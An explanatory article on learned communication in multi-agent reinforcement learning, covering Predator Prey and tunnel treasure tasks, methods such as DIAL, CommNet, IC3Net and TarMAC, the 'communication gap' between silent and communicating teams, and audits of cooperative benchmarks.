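# Predator Prey, Treasure Hunt and other multi-agent tasks that depend on communication

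## Agents that see little and learn to send messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent takes in some information about the environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In many such tasks no agent sees the whole environment, a condition called partial observability. For example, a car near a junction may be unable to see another car around the corner. One remedy is to give the agents a channel for sending messages to each other.

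Designers can fix the code for the agents' messages in advance, or they can start with meaningless messages and let the agents develop a code in training. A code developed this way is called a learned protocol. Much of the research on learned protocols uses small artificial tasks in which no agent sees enough to act well alone. In Predator Prey, several agents search a grid for prey that each can see only at close range. In Treasure Hunt, an agent has to find treasure that another agent can see or reach.

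### Pursuit games on grids

Predator Prey descends from older pursuit games, in which hunters chase prey across a grid. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a game to test whether agents that share information do better than the same number of agents that do not. The prey moved at random. A hunter sensed prey only within a limited visual field, as a pair of numbers giving the prey's relative position, such as (−2, 2). Tan then had two hunters tell each other at every step what they sensed and how they moved, so a hunter with no prey in sight could act on its partner's sighting.

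Whether sharing sightings helped depended on how far the hunters could see. At the shortest of three ranges, hunters that shared sightings took more steps to catch a prey in training than independent hunters did, and about as many in the tests afterwards. At the middle range they took about as many steps in training and fewer in the tests, and at the longest range they took fewer in both. Tan's explanation for the shortest range is that a hunter with such short sight could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

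Sharing helped more clearly in a joint task, in which two hunters had to be on or beside the prey to catch it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often went after different ones and failed. Hunters that shared sightings and positions learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to tell apart, but they eventually did much better than independent hunters. Part of that gain didn't require messages, since hunters that only sensed their partner's position also beat the independent ones.

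Tan fixed the meaning of the messages and left open whether agents could learn to communicate. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found only a few earlier attempts to answer that question. Two of them used predator-prey tasks. Kasai and colleagues (2008) had agents learn the content of a message with simple lookup tables, and Giles and Jim (2002) evolved protocols with a method modelled on natural selection.

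### The decision process with messages

The usual formal description of these tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, give a version with these parts:

- The state *s* describes the whole environment at one moment, including the situation of every agent. No agent sees it directly.
- Each agent *i* receives an observation *ω<sub>i</sub>*, which depends on the state but in general reveals only part of it.
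- Each agent chooses an action *a<sub>i</sub>* by its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action open to it.
- The environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on the actions of all agents together.
- The team receives a reward *r*, which also depends on the state and the joint action.

The agents aim to maximise the expected discounted return, *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. If *γ* is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes.

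At each step, an agent also chooses a message *m<sub>i</sub>*, which other agents receive. In the setting of Foerster and colleagues, the message does not directly affect the environment or the reward. Much of the difficulty comes from this, because a message increases the reward only if it leads another agent to act better. Foerster and colleagues also point out that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state.

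At each time step in the method Das and colleagues use, an agent in a search team receives its observation, perhaps an empty patch of grid, and one vector (a list of numbers) that combines the messages its teammates sent on the previous step. Both go into its memory, a recurrent neural network whose internal state summarizes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far. From the updated memory, one part of the network computes a probability for each move and another computes the outgoing message. The agent then moves and the environment changes. Teammates receive the message on the next step, so a sighting is already one step old when they can use it. The memory also matters because a single report of the prey's location may have to guide many moves.

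### Two ways to train a message

Sender and receiver have to learn together, which makes early training difficult. A useful message brings a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and the receiver cannot learn to interpret messages until the sender uses them with some consistency. Random exploration seldom produces consistent messages and correct interpretation at the same time. Foerster and colleagues compared two approaches to this problem.

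In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is another action an agent can choose. Each agent's network estimates the reward that will follow each possible move and each possible message. The agent usually picks the move and the message with the highest estimates, but occasionally picks at random, and it updates its estimates based on what happens.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender much more to learn from. During training, the sender's message can take any real value and feeds directly into the receiver's network, so backpropagation can treat the two networks as one. Backpropagation works backwards from an error at the output to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each number inside the network would alter the error. Because the message is one of these numbers, the gradient runs from the receiver's error back through the channel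 to the sender.

Foerster and colleagues use a small game to explain why RIAL can get stuck. Agent 1 sees one random bit and agent 2 sees another. Agent 1 sends a one-bit message, and agent 2 then picks one of two actions, which earns +1 or −1 depending on both bits. Before any protocol exists, agent 2 is right half the time whatever agent 1 sends. Either message therefore earns an average reward of zero, and RIAL gives agent 1 no reason to favour either. DIAL computes a gradient that shows how agent 2's error in each play would have changed if the message had been slightly different. This gradient depends on what agent 2 saw and did, and it does not cancel out over many plays. It also covers every component of the message, whereas RIAL learns only about the message the agent chose.

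Their experiments mostly support this. In one task, a riddle, a warden takes prisoners one at a time and at random to a room with a light switch, which serves as a one-bit channel. They all go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three prisoners, every variant learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes (complete plays of the game), and DIAL learned it much sooner than RIAL when each used a single network for all agents. With four prisoners, RIAL agents that each trained a separate network did no better than agents without a channel. Sharing one network also helped considerably, as DIAL with separate networks did only about as well as RIAL with a shared one. The difference between DIAL and RIAL was clearer in a game where two agents each had to identify the handwritten digit the other saw, with one bit to send per step. DIAL produced a binary code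 for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) had a similar idea at about the same time in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*. Their system, CommNet, treats the whole team as one large network in which the messages are internal connections. When the task supplies only a reward, reinforcement learning provides the training signal, and backpropagation carries it through the messages.

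After training, CommNet agents still send continuous messages, which are vectors of real numbers, while DIAL agents send discrete ones, in which each positive value becomes a 1 and every other value a 0. This rounding could easily make a learned code unusable, so Foerster and colleagues add random noise to the messages during training, which pushes them towards two well-separated values.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also compared CommNet's continuous vectors with discrete symbols trained by trial and error. In their traffic task, cars that see only a 3×3 area must cross a junction, and any collision counts as a failure. With the simplest type of network, the failure rate was 20.6% without messages, 15.8% with discrete symbols and 2.2% with CommNet, although the first two figures varied widely between training runs. Messages helped less on a harder layout with four connected junctions, where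 the failure rate was 26.9% without messages, 28.2% with discrete symbols and 22.5% with CommNet.

Passing gradients through the channel relies on an assumption called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one algorithm has access to every agent's network. Afterwards, each agent runs on its own observations and the messages it receives. The assumption causes no problem for a group of robots trained on a simulator, an example Foerster and colleagues give. It fails if separate developers train the agents and keep the networks private, because nobody can then compute a gradient from one agent's error to another agent's message.

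### Combining what arrives

An agent with nine teammates may receive nine messages at once and needs a way to make them into one input. CommNet takes the plain average. For agent *j* in a team of *N*, the incoming vector is

*c<sub>j</sub>* = (1 / (*N* − 1)) · Σ<sub>*k*≠*j*</sub> *h<sub>k</sub>*

where *h<sub>k</sub>* is the internal state of agent *k*. The formula works for a team of any size and in any order, so agents can join or leave. It can also be enough for real coordination. In one of the tests by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity. Without messages they covered 59% of the levers, and with CommNet, trained on reward alone, 94%.

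Averaging messages dilutes the useful ones. If one agent of ten has seen the prey, its report makes up a ninth of what each teammate receives, and the other eight reports come from agents that have seen nothing. Trained agents seem to adapt to this. Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined the vectors that cars sent at the junction and found that many were close to zero. Vectors near zero interfere less with the few that carry information when the messages are averaged.

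*Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) made this near-silence an explicit choice. In its system, IC3Net, each agent has a gate, a small extra output that decides whether the agent sends a message on the next step. If the gate is shut, the agent adds zero to the average. Gradients don't pass through a yes-or-no decision, so IC3Net trains the gate with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes a choice more likely when good rewards follow it. The agents still learn what to send by backpropagation. IC3Net also trains each agent on its own reward instead of a team average, so it can be used where agents compete and may gain by keeping quiet.

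The gate removes unneeded messages, but the remaining ones are still diluted because IC3Net divides their sum by the number of all other agents, including silent ones. Based on preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues suggest keeping the gate open throughout fully cooperative tasks. In Predator Prey, IC3Net's clearest advantage over CommNet came on the largest grid.

TarMAC, the system of Das and colleagues, lets receivers give the same message different weights. Each message has a signature, which indicates what sort of agent the message is for, and a value, which holds the content. The receiver computes a query from its own memory and compares it with each signature by a dot product, a measure of how well two vectors match. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values, so one relevant message among nine can arrive at almost full strength.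 In a test where four agents searched an image for shapes of different colours, an agent looking for blue put more weight on a teammate's messages as the teammate passed a blue shape, and the agent later reached that spot itself.

The benefit of attention depends on whether the receivers need different information. When all four agents had to find red on a 50×50 image, they succeeded 83.6% of the time without messages and 89.5% with them, whether TarMAC weighted the messages by attention or averaged them. When the agents had different targets, they succeeded 69.1% of the time without messages, 82.4% with averaging and 85.8% with attention. Averaged messages thus added 13.3 percentage points, and attention added another 3.4.

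On a hard traffic layout, CommNet reached 78.9% success and TarMAC reached 84.6% with one round of messages before each action. A second round gave a larger gain, raising TarMAC's success to 97.1%. Messages of a single number worked almost as well on that task as messages of 64. TarMAC's attention weights never fall quite to zero, so every listener always receives some information. Das and colleagues therefore combined TarMAC with IC3Net's gate for tasks in which agents have opposing interests.

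These systems date from 2016 to 2018. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) found that recent work concentrates on attention and on graph-based communication, in which agents exchange messages only along certain links, such as those to near neighbours. Wittner also found that no single method is best for every task.

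## What makes a task depend on communication

Some tasks gain far more from a channel than others. Messages helped trained agents much more in the task with five levers, for example, than when four agents all searched an image for red. A task depends on communication to the extent that the best possible team with a channel does better than the best possible team without one. The difference is the communication gap:

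*G* = *V<sub>C</sub>* − *V*<sub>0</sub>

where *V<sub>C</sub>* is the highest expected total reward that any team can earn with the channel, and *V*<sub>0</sub> is the highest that any team can earn in silence. If messages cost nothing, the gap cannot be negative, because a team can always ignore its channel.

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved that if messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and unchanged, and can hold a whole observation, no team does better than one whose agents tell each other everything they observe. Agents that share all their observations can work out which messages any other team would have sent, even a team whose agents sometimes keep quiet or lie. They can then act as that team would have acted, so they get at least as much reward. Under these conditions, *V<sub>C</sub>* is therefore the reward a single controller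 would get if it received every agent's observations and chose every agent's actions.

A large gap can mean that a silent team cannot solve the task at all. In the one-bit game that Foerster and colleagues use, the right action for agent 2 depends on a bit that only agent 1 sees, so without a message agent 2 can do no better than chance. In other tasks, such as searching a small area, a silent team succeeds but takes longer, because an agent that searches thoroughly will find its target without a message.

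### A treasure in one of four tunnels

The gap is easy to calculate in a small example. A treasure lies in one of four tunnels, each equally likely. One agent knows which tunnel it is in, and another, the collector, has to fetch it. The score is the number of tunnels the collector enters, including the right one, and lower is better.

Without a message, the collector's best strategy is to search the tunnels one by one without repeating any. It is equally likely to find the treasure in the first, second, third or fourth tunnel it enters, so on average it enters (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 tunnels. If it receives the correct tunnel number, it enters only one, so the communication gap is 1.5 tunnels. Agents in the Treasure Hunt task face a similar situation.

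In this version, the silent collector always finds the treasure eventually if there is no time limit. If there is time to enter only one tunnel, the silent collector succeeds in 25% of cases and the informed one in all of them. With time for two tunnels, the silent collector succeeds in 50% of cases. The length of an episode can therefore determine whether a task is impossible without communication or only slower.

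A message needs log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 2 bits to name one of four tunnels, but the first bit saves more searching than the second. A one-bit message identifying which pair of tunnels holds the treasure lowers the average number of tunnels entered from 2.5 to 1.5, and a second bit lowers it to 1. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, add a cost for each message to the decision process and point out that agents may then do better to send less than they know. For example, if the cost of each bit equals that of entering 0.6 of a tunnel, the average total is 2.5 with no message, 2.1 with one bit and 2.2 with two, so the one-bit message is best.

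With *n* tunnels, the gap is (*n* − 1) / 2, while the message needs only log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits. For 16 tunnels, the gap is 7.5 and the message is 4 bits, so a short message can be very valuable if it replaces a long search.

The number of bits needed depends on how many different things the receiver might have to do, which can be fewer than the number of possible goal locations. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, tested this on 5×5 grids. A sender saw the goal and sent one message at the start, and a receiver had to walk from the centre to the goal. In an empty room with 24 possible goals, performance stopped improving at about 8 or 9 different messages. In a layout whose walls left fewer routes, it peaked at about 4. These figures roughly match the number of shortest paths needed to pass through every possible goal. A receiver that knows which path to take will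 come across the goal on the way, so the sender does not need to specify where on the path it lies.

### Three conditions for a gap

The tunnel task has a gap because it meets three conditions:

1. One agent knows something that another agent does not.
2. This knowledge would change what the other agent should do.
3. The other agent cannot get it in time by looking, remembering or inferring.

Information that meets all three conditions is private in the sense that matters for communication. Many partially observable tasks meet only some of them.

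In Goldman and Zilberstein's main example, two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible. Neither sees the other, and their movements sometimes fail, so each robot knows its own position but is unsure of its partner's. If there is only one possible meeting place, such as the lander that brought them, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because each robot should take the quickest route there wherever the other one is. With several meeting places, a robot that has fallen behind might do better to head for a nearer one, but only if its partner changes course too. What each robot should do then depends on its partner's position as well as its own.

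Agents can also get missing information without messages from each other. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) describes a grid with treasures in three corners, only one of which gives a reward. When an agent visits an "oracle" in the fourth corner, it reveals the right treasure for a single step. All agents share the same observation, so each sees the answer and has to remember it. The task requires exploration and memory, but a communication channel would add nothing because no agent sees anything the others don't.

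Inference can be just as effective. Goldman and Zilberstein mention places with room for only one robot, so a robot there knows that its partner is somewhere else. They also consider features of the environment that both robots can observe but neither can control, such as the weather. The robots could agree beforehand to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it does not.

### Hard cases for the definition

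Pynadath and Tambe show that messages don't change the best reward a team can achieve if every agent sees the whole state, because no agent knows anything the others don't. They show the same for agents that observe nothing, because those agents are all equally ignorant. Messages can therefore raise the best achievable reward only if the agents see something and see different things. The first result holds even when two agents must avoid choosing the same job, because the definition compares the best joint policies, and a joint policy can settle in advance who does what.

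An advance plan can also replace messages when agents see little, but whether it does depends on what the reward measures. If four collectors stand before the four tunnels and each enters the tunnel with its own number, one of them finds the treasure on the first move. If the reward penalizes only time, the team does as well as it would with messages. If it penalizes each tunnel entered, the team incurs four penalties where an informed team would incur one, and even a single collector searching alone would do better on average.

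The lever task shows how designers can make silent plans less useful. If the same five agents always played, each could always pull its own lever, and they would cover all five without communicating. Drawing the five from a pool of 500 prevents this, because no agent knows which others are playing. The best silent plan divides the pool into five groups of 100 and gives each group a different lever. Two or more of the five agents usually come from the same group, so the plan covers only about 67% of the levers on average. With an ideal channel, the agents could compare identity numbers, take the levers in that order and cover 100%, so the communication gap is about 33 percentage points.

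Another difficulty is that agents can signal without a channel, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. In their example, two robots agree that if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain location, they will meet at one place, and otherwise at another. Robot 2 can then tell its partner where to meet by choosing where to stand. Similarly, if the collector in the tunnel task can see its teammate, the teammate can walk to the entrance of the right tunnel, and its four possible positions carry the same 2 bits as a message. The communication gap then shrinks to the time the walk takes. Pynadath and Tambe still classify such a team as having no communication, because they separate messages from actions that change the environment. The gap measures only what a channel adds to the signals agents can already send by acting, so designers who want a large gap have to keep the agents from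 watching each other.

In *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, Lo and Sengupta (2022) use a version of Predator Prey that they call communication-essential. Four predators hunt two prey on a 7×7 grid. Each predator sees prey only within a 3×3 area and never sees another predator. The predators have to surround a prey completely to capture it. The team's reward is 10 for a capture, −0.5 for a failed attempt and −0.01 for every step.

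The predators depend on messages only because success depends on where the other predators are and no predator can see them. The penalty for failed attempts doesn't create this dependence, since predators that could see the whole grid would know when to attack without being told. The penalty in this task is also small compared with the reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the expected reward is positive when 10*q* is greater than 0.5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 1/21 (about 5%). Silent predators would therefore still have good reason to try. A heavier penalty can widen the gap between teams that communicate and teams that don't. If the penalty were 10, silent predators would need a success rate above 50%, and the best silent team might not attack at all.

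### Trained teams are not the best teams

The definition compares the best possible teams, while nearly all published results compare trained ones, partly because the best teams are often too hard to find. Pynadath and Tambe show that finding the best silent team is in general NEXP-complete, which means that no efficient method can solve every case. With free messages the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, about as hard as planning for a single agent that sees only part of its environment. The best silent team is therefore usually harder to find than the best communicating one. It can be calculated for tasks with four tunnels or five levers, but seldom for a task that researchers would use as a benchmark.

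Training can distort the gap in either direction. If the trained team with a channel falls short of the best such team by *e<sub>C</sub>*, and the trained silent team falls short of the best silent team by *e*<sub>0</sub>, then

measured gap = *G* + *e*<sub>0</sub> − *e<sub>C</sub>*

Comparing a team that can communicate with a silent one overestimates the value of messages if the silent team is badly trained, and underestimates it if the communicating team is. Both errors are known in the lever task. The silent agents covered 59% of the levers, 8 points below the best silent plan and also below the 67% they would cover by choosing at random. CommNet covered 94%, 6 points below the maximum. The two errors happen to nearly cancel out, so the measured gap of 35 points is close to the true gap of about 33.

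Traffic Junction, where cars must cross a junction without colliding, is a more typical case. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' tests, cars that could not communicate but could see the cells around them usually avoided collisions. Singh and colleagues reduced vision to zero to "ensure that task is not solvable without communication". Each car then sees only its own cell, and knows its route and its last action. At each step it chooses gas or brake. A car receives a penalty of 10 for a collision, and a small penalty that grows with its time on the road discourages it from waiting forever.

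Singh and colleagues trained two kinds of team whose cars did not communicate. Each car learned from its own reward in one kind and from the team's average reward in the other. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision.

| Level | Silent, own reward | Silent, team reward | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.8 | 30.2 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Medium | 3.4 | 3.4 | 54.3 | 89.3 |
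| Hard | 35.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 72.4 |

On the medium level, IC3Net's result is 86 percentage points above that of either silent team. Only a very poor silent baseline could explain such a large difference, so the task almost certainly depends on communication. The evidence is less clear on the hard level, where IC3Net is 25 points ahead of the better silent team but CommNet is only 3 points ahead, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Singh and colleagues kept IC3Net's gate open in these tests, so both systems sent messages all the time. They attribute IC3Net's better results to training each car on its own reward. Someone who tested only CommNet could easily have concluded that messages hardly matter on the hard level.

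Silent cars also do much better on the hard level than on the medium one, which Singh and colleagues attribute to lighter traffic. By the end of training, the probability that a new car arrives at an entry point is 0.2 per step on the medium level but only 0.05 on the hard level, because a larger layout with more entry points would otherwise be too crowded to cross. With fewer cars on the road, more episodes pass without a collision even if no cars communicate. When no other car is near, a message about the others' positions would not change what a car should do. A single success rate therefore combines moments when the cars need messages with many when they don't.

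Even the results for the medium level do not show what the best silent team could achieve. If the cars had a common clock, they might be able to follow a timetable that gives each road its turn at the junction, like traffic lights. The comparison covers only trained teams, and the performance of a trained silent team is a lower limit on what is possible without communication. Proving that a task depends on communication requires an upper limit on what silent teams can achieve, like the one calculated for the tunnels.

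Trained teams with a communication channel sometimes score lower than silent teams. Singh and colleagues also had ten units explore a map in the computer game StarCraft to find an enemy. On the smaller of two maps, silent teams succeeded in 35.4% of episodes with individual rewards and 18.0% with a team reward, while CommNet succeeded in 9.2%. The best possible team with a channel could not do worse than the best silent team, so this must be a failure of training. Singh and colleagues noticed that CommNet's agents tended to gather in one place and explore from there, which slowed the search. IC3Net, which used its own training method, reached 64.2% on the same task, although its results varied widely between runs.

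### Audits of cooperative benchmarks

Recent audits suggest that many popular cooperative tasks require less shared information than their formal descriptions imply. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) started with a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. Each agent normally sees its two neighbours' previous actions, but Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents that observed nothing. Agents with observations scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it, while blind agents scored 8.94 and 9.23 respectively. The agents had settled on fixed habits during training, so they could predict each other's actions without observing them.

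These habits were useless with unfamiliar partners. When agents with fixed rules replaced two of the four, every type of team scored between 4.0 and 4.8. Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle from what they saw, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Whether the agents used their observations depended on the design of the task. Whether agents use messages also depends on it, because agents that train together can become so predictable that they have little to tell each other.

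Established benchmarks have similar weaknesses. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other clues, networks without memory did almost as well as networks with it. In MABrax, where several agents control different parts of one simulated robot, networks without memory did better, and in some versions even blind agents made progress. Tessera and colleagues also cite Ellis and colleagues, who found that on many maps in SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles, agents could succeed by following a fixed sequence of actions and ignoring their observations.

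A larger audit followed about seven months later. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined trained agents in 37 scenarios, including Hanabi, MABrax and tasks based on StarCraft and the cooking game Overcooked. Agents needed memory to do well in only 43% of them. To measure whether one agent has information that bears on another's actions, the audit uses a quantity called private information flow:

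PIF<sub>*i*→*j*</sub> = I(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *o<sub>i</sub>* ; *a<sub>j</sub>* | *h<sub>j</sub>*, *o<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *h* is an agent's past observations and actions, *o* is its current observation and *a* is its action. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much agent *i*'s knowledge helps to predict what agent *j* does, beyond what *j*'s own knowledge already predicts. A related measure leaves out the current observations and captures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action.

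The Multi-Particle Environments were the only family of tasks to meet all four of the audit's criteria in every scenario. One of them, Speaker-Listener, is a minimal example of a task with private information. The speaker sees the goal but cannot move, and the listener can move but learns about the goal only from a three-number message the speaker sends. Of the three tasks in this family that Tessera and colleagues studied most closely, one agent's past influenced another's actions most strongly in Speaker-Listener, and memory also helped most there. Agents relied much less on their history in Simple Reference, another of the three, where information about the goal is available again at every step.

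The 43% figure is not the share of tasks that depend on communication. The oracle task needs memory but no messages, and the collector in the tunnels needs a message even if it can act on that message at once. The audit's measures also describe what trained agents do. If one agent's knowledge helps predict another's actions, the team may be using information it would not need with a better plan that uses no messages. None of the measures compares the same team with and without a communication channel. The 37 scenarios include neither Traffic Junction nor the grid version of Predator Prey.

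## Predator Prey: searching a grid with limited sight

In the grid version of Predator Prey that Singh and colleagues built to test IC3Net, predators search for a prey that never moves. Each episode starts with the prey and several predators on random cells of a square grid. At each step, a predator moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. A predator that reaches the prey remains there. The episode ends when every predator has reached the prey or time runs out, which happens after 20 steps on a 5×5 grid, 40 on a 10×10 and 80 on a 20×20.

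Singh and colleagues report results for teams of 3, 5 and 10 predators on the three grids, but their appendix gives the team sizes as 5, 10 and 20. The difference matters because a larger team searches faster. The commands that run the task in *IC3Net*, the public code for the same work by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, use 3, 5 and 10, so the published results are almost certainly for the smaller teams. The commands also set vision to 0 on the 5×5 grid, where a predator sees only its own cell, and to 1 on the two larger grids, where it sees a 3×3 square.

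### Three ways to reward arrival

A predator loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the prey. What it receives afterwards depends on whether the setting is cooperative, mixed or competitive. Singh and colleagues write the reward of predator *i* at step *t* as

*r<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = −0.05 · *δ<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *δ<sub>i</sub>*) · *n<sub>t</sub><sup>λ</sup>* · 0.05 · |*λ*|

where *δ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 until the predator arrives and 0 afterwards, and *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of predators on the prey. The exponent *λ* is 1 in the cooperative setting, 0 in the mixed one and −1 in the competitive one.

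In the cooperative setting, three predators on the prey earn 0.15 each per step, so a predator that has arrived gains whenever another joins it. In the competitive setting, the predators on the prey split 0.05 per step, so the second arrival cuts the first predator's reward from 0.05 to 0.025. In the mixed setting, a predator's reward per step doesn't depend on how many others have arrived.

The formula and the description don't match for the mixed setting. With *λ* = 0, the formula gives a predator on the prey a reward of zero, but Singh and colleagues say in the same appendix that it receives 0.05 per step. This difference could affect what the agents learn to send. If a predator received 0.05 per step until the last one arrived, helping the others arrive sooner would slightly reduce its total reward. With a reward of zero, helping would not change its total, which fits Singh and colleagues'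 statement that communicating brings no loss or benefit in this setting.

### How little a predator sees

With vision 1, a predator on the 10×10 grid sees at most 9 of the 100 cells, and only 4 if it is in a corner. If five predators are placed at random, the chance that at least one sees the prey at the start is about one in three. On the 20×20 grid, 9 cells are just over 2% of the total, and the chance falls to about one in five, even with ten predators.

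Each move reveals at most three new cells, so a single predator needs at least 31 moves to see every cell of the 10×10 grid. It can just do this within the 40-move limit. A team can therefore succeed on this grid without communicating, but slowly.

On the 20×20 grid, by contrast, a predator can see at most 9 + 3 × 80 = 249 of the 400 cells in 80 moves, so without help it finds the prey in at most 62% of episodes. All ten predators have to reach the prey, so the same limit applies to a silent team's success rate, unless its members can learn something from the movements of predators next to them. A team that can communicate has much more time to search, because after the first sighting even the farthest teammate needs at most 38 moves to reach the prey. This upper limit on silent teams, which is missing for Traffic Junction, shows that performance on the largest grid depends on communication,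 however well a silent team is trained.

### An episode with messages and one without

Suppose five predators with vision 1 are searching the 10×10 grid and the prey is in column 9, row 2. Predator A starts in column 7, row 4, and sees nothing. It moves one cell to the right and again sees nothing. After it moves up to row 3, the prey appears at the corner of its view. It reaches the prey on its fourth move.

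If the predators can communicate, A sends a message as soon as it sees the prey, and its teammates can act on the message from their fourth move. The farthest teammate, predator E, is then in column 2, row 9, 14 moves from the prey. E reaches the prey on its 17th move, and the episode ends then if the others have also reached it.

Without messages, A still reaches the prey on its fourth move, but the other four have to keep searching. A's position doesn't help them, because any predator close enough to see A there would also see the prey. E may have to search most of the grid, and the episode lasts until all five have found the prey.

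The message "the prey is here" saves the most time, but predators can also help each other before anyone has seen the prey. If E reports that it has searched the lower left corner, its teammates can look elsewhere. Five predators that never look at the same cell twice together reveal up to 15 new cells per step, and could search the whole grid in as few as four moves from ideal starting positions. A silent team gains nothing by dividing the grid, because the predator that finds the prey could not call the others.

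Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention that agents can report both sightings and empty regions, and note that this makes it hard to say in advance when an agent should send a message. A sighting is clearly worth reporting, but whether an empty region is depends on who was about to search it.

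### Results on the three grids

The table gives the average number of steps that Singh and colleagues' teams took in the mixed setting. For comparison, the third column gives a calculated minimum, which is the average time the last predator would take to arrive if all the predators knew the prey's cell from the start. The results are from 2018, so they reflect what early systems could do.

| Grid | Predators | Prey's cell known | Silent, own reward | Silent, team reward | CommNet | IC3Net |
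|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 3 | 4.6 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 10×10 | 5 | 10.3 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| 20×20 | 10 | about 23 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 52.4 |

On the 10×10 grid, messages cut the time to finish by more than half. CommNet and IC3Net both took at most about three steps longer than a team that knows where the prey is from the start, and they needed some of those steps to find it. Neither has much room to improve, so this grid can't show which is better.

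On the 20×20 grid, CommNet did no better than the silent teams. All three took close to the limit of 80 steps, so in most episodes at least one predator never reached the prey. Because episodes stop at 80 steps, the results don't show how long these teams would have needed with unlimited time. Singh and colleagues saw CommNet's predators gather in one place on this grid, as its agents did in StarCraft, and ten predators searching side by side see little more than one does.

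To separate the effects of IC3Net's gate and its individual rewards, Singh and colleagues also trained a team with individual rewards and the gate always open. On the 20×20 grid, its members took 50.2 steps:

| | Silent | Messages at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Team's average reward | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Own reward | 75.0 | 50.2 |

Neither a channel nor individual rewards made much difference alone, but together they cut the time by about a third. IC3Net's gate did not contribute, since the team without it was about two steps faster, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Individual rewards probably matter here because a team average reflects little of each predator's own choices. If one of ten predators reaches the prey, the average rises by only a tenth of its gain, and the rest of the average depends on the other nine.

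CommNet's failure on this grid is also limited to the mixed setting. In the cooperative setting, Singh and colleagues report the average reward per predator instead of the number of steps. On the 20×20 grid, CommNet earned 20.0 and IC3Net 21.1, while the silent teams earned 5.8 with individual rewards and 5.0 with a team reward. A reward that grows with each arrival probably gives CommNet's agents a much clearer incentive to bring the others to the prey. The two measures also reflect partial success differently. If only nine of the ten predators arrive, the episode takes the full 80 steps, but those nine still collect most of the reward.

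In the cooperative setting on the 10×10 grid, episodes seem to have continued to the 40-step limit after all five predators had reached the prey, although Singh and colleagues describe episodes as ending at that point. When all five are on the prey, each earns 0.25 per step. If they had all arrived after 13 steps and stayed until the limit, each would have collected 27 × 0.25 = 6.75 after the last arrival, which is close to the reported average rewards of 6.94 for CommNet and 6.85 for IC3Net.

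In the bachelor's thesis *Vision and Communication in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Makaske (2022) repeated two of these experiments on the 5×5 grid with the public code. IC3Net took 9.2 steps in the mixed setting, compared with 8.9 in the original, and earned 1.52 in the cooperative setting, compared with 1.57. Each new result comes from a single training run, but they are close enough to suggest that the original figures are sound for the smallest grid. Makaske did not repeat the 20×20 experiment.

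### When predators choose to send

Singh and colleagues trained IC3Net on the 5×5 grid under all three rewards and recorded how often each agent opened its gate to send messages. They also gave the prey a gate so it could send messages to the predators. The prey could not move, but it earned 0.05 for every step until a predator caught it and nothing afterwards, so it had a reason to keep its position secret.

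In the cooperative setting, the predators sent messages almost all the time. In the competitive setting they rarely did, and any that sent messages stopped once they reached the prey. Singh and colleagues explain that even competing predators find the prey sooner if they share information during the search. Competing predators therefore have a reason to report empty cells while searching, but to withhold the prey's position once they reach it, because each additional predator reduces the reward of those already there.

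In the mixed setting, the predators sent messages some of the time. A predator gains nothing directly from its own messages, so training does little to open or close the gate. This makes the gate's average hard to interpret.

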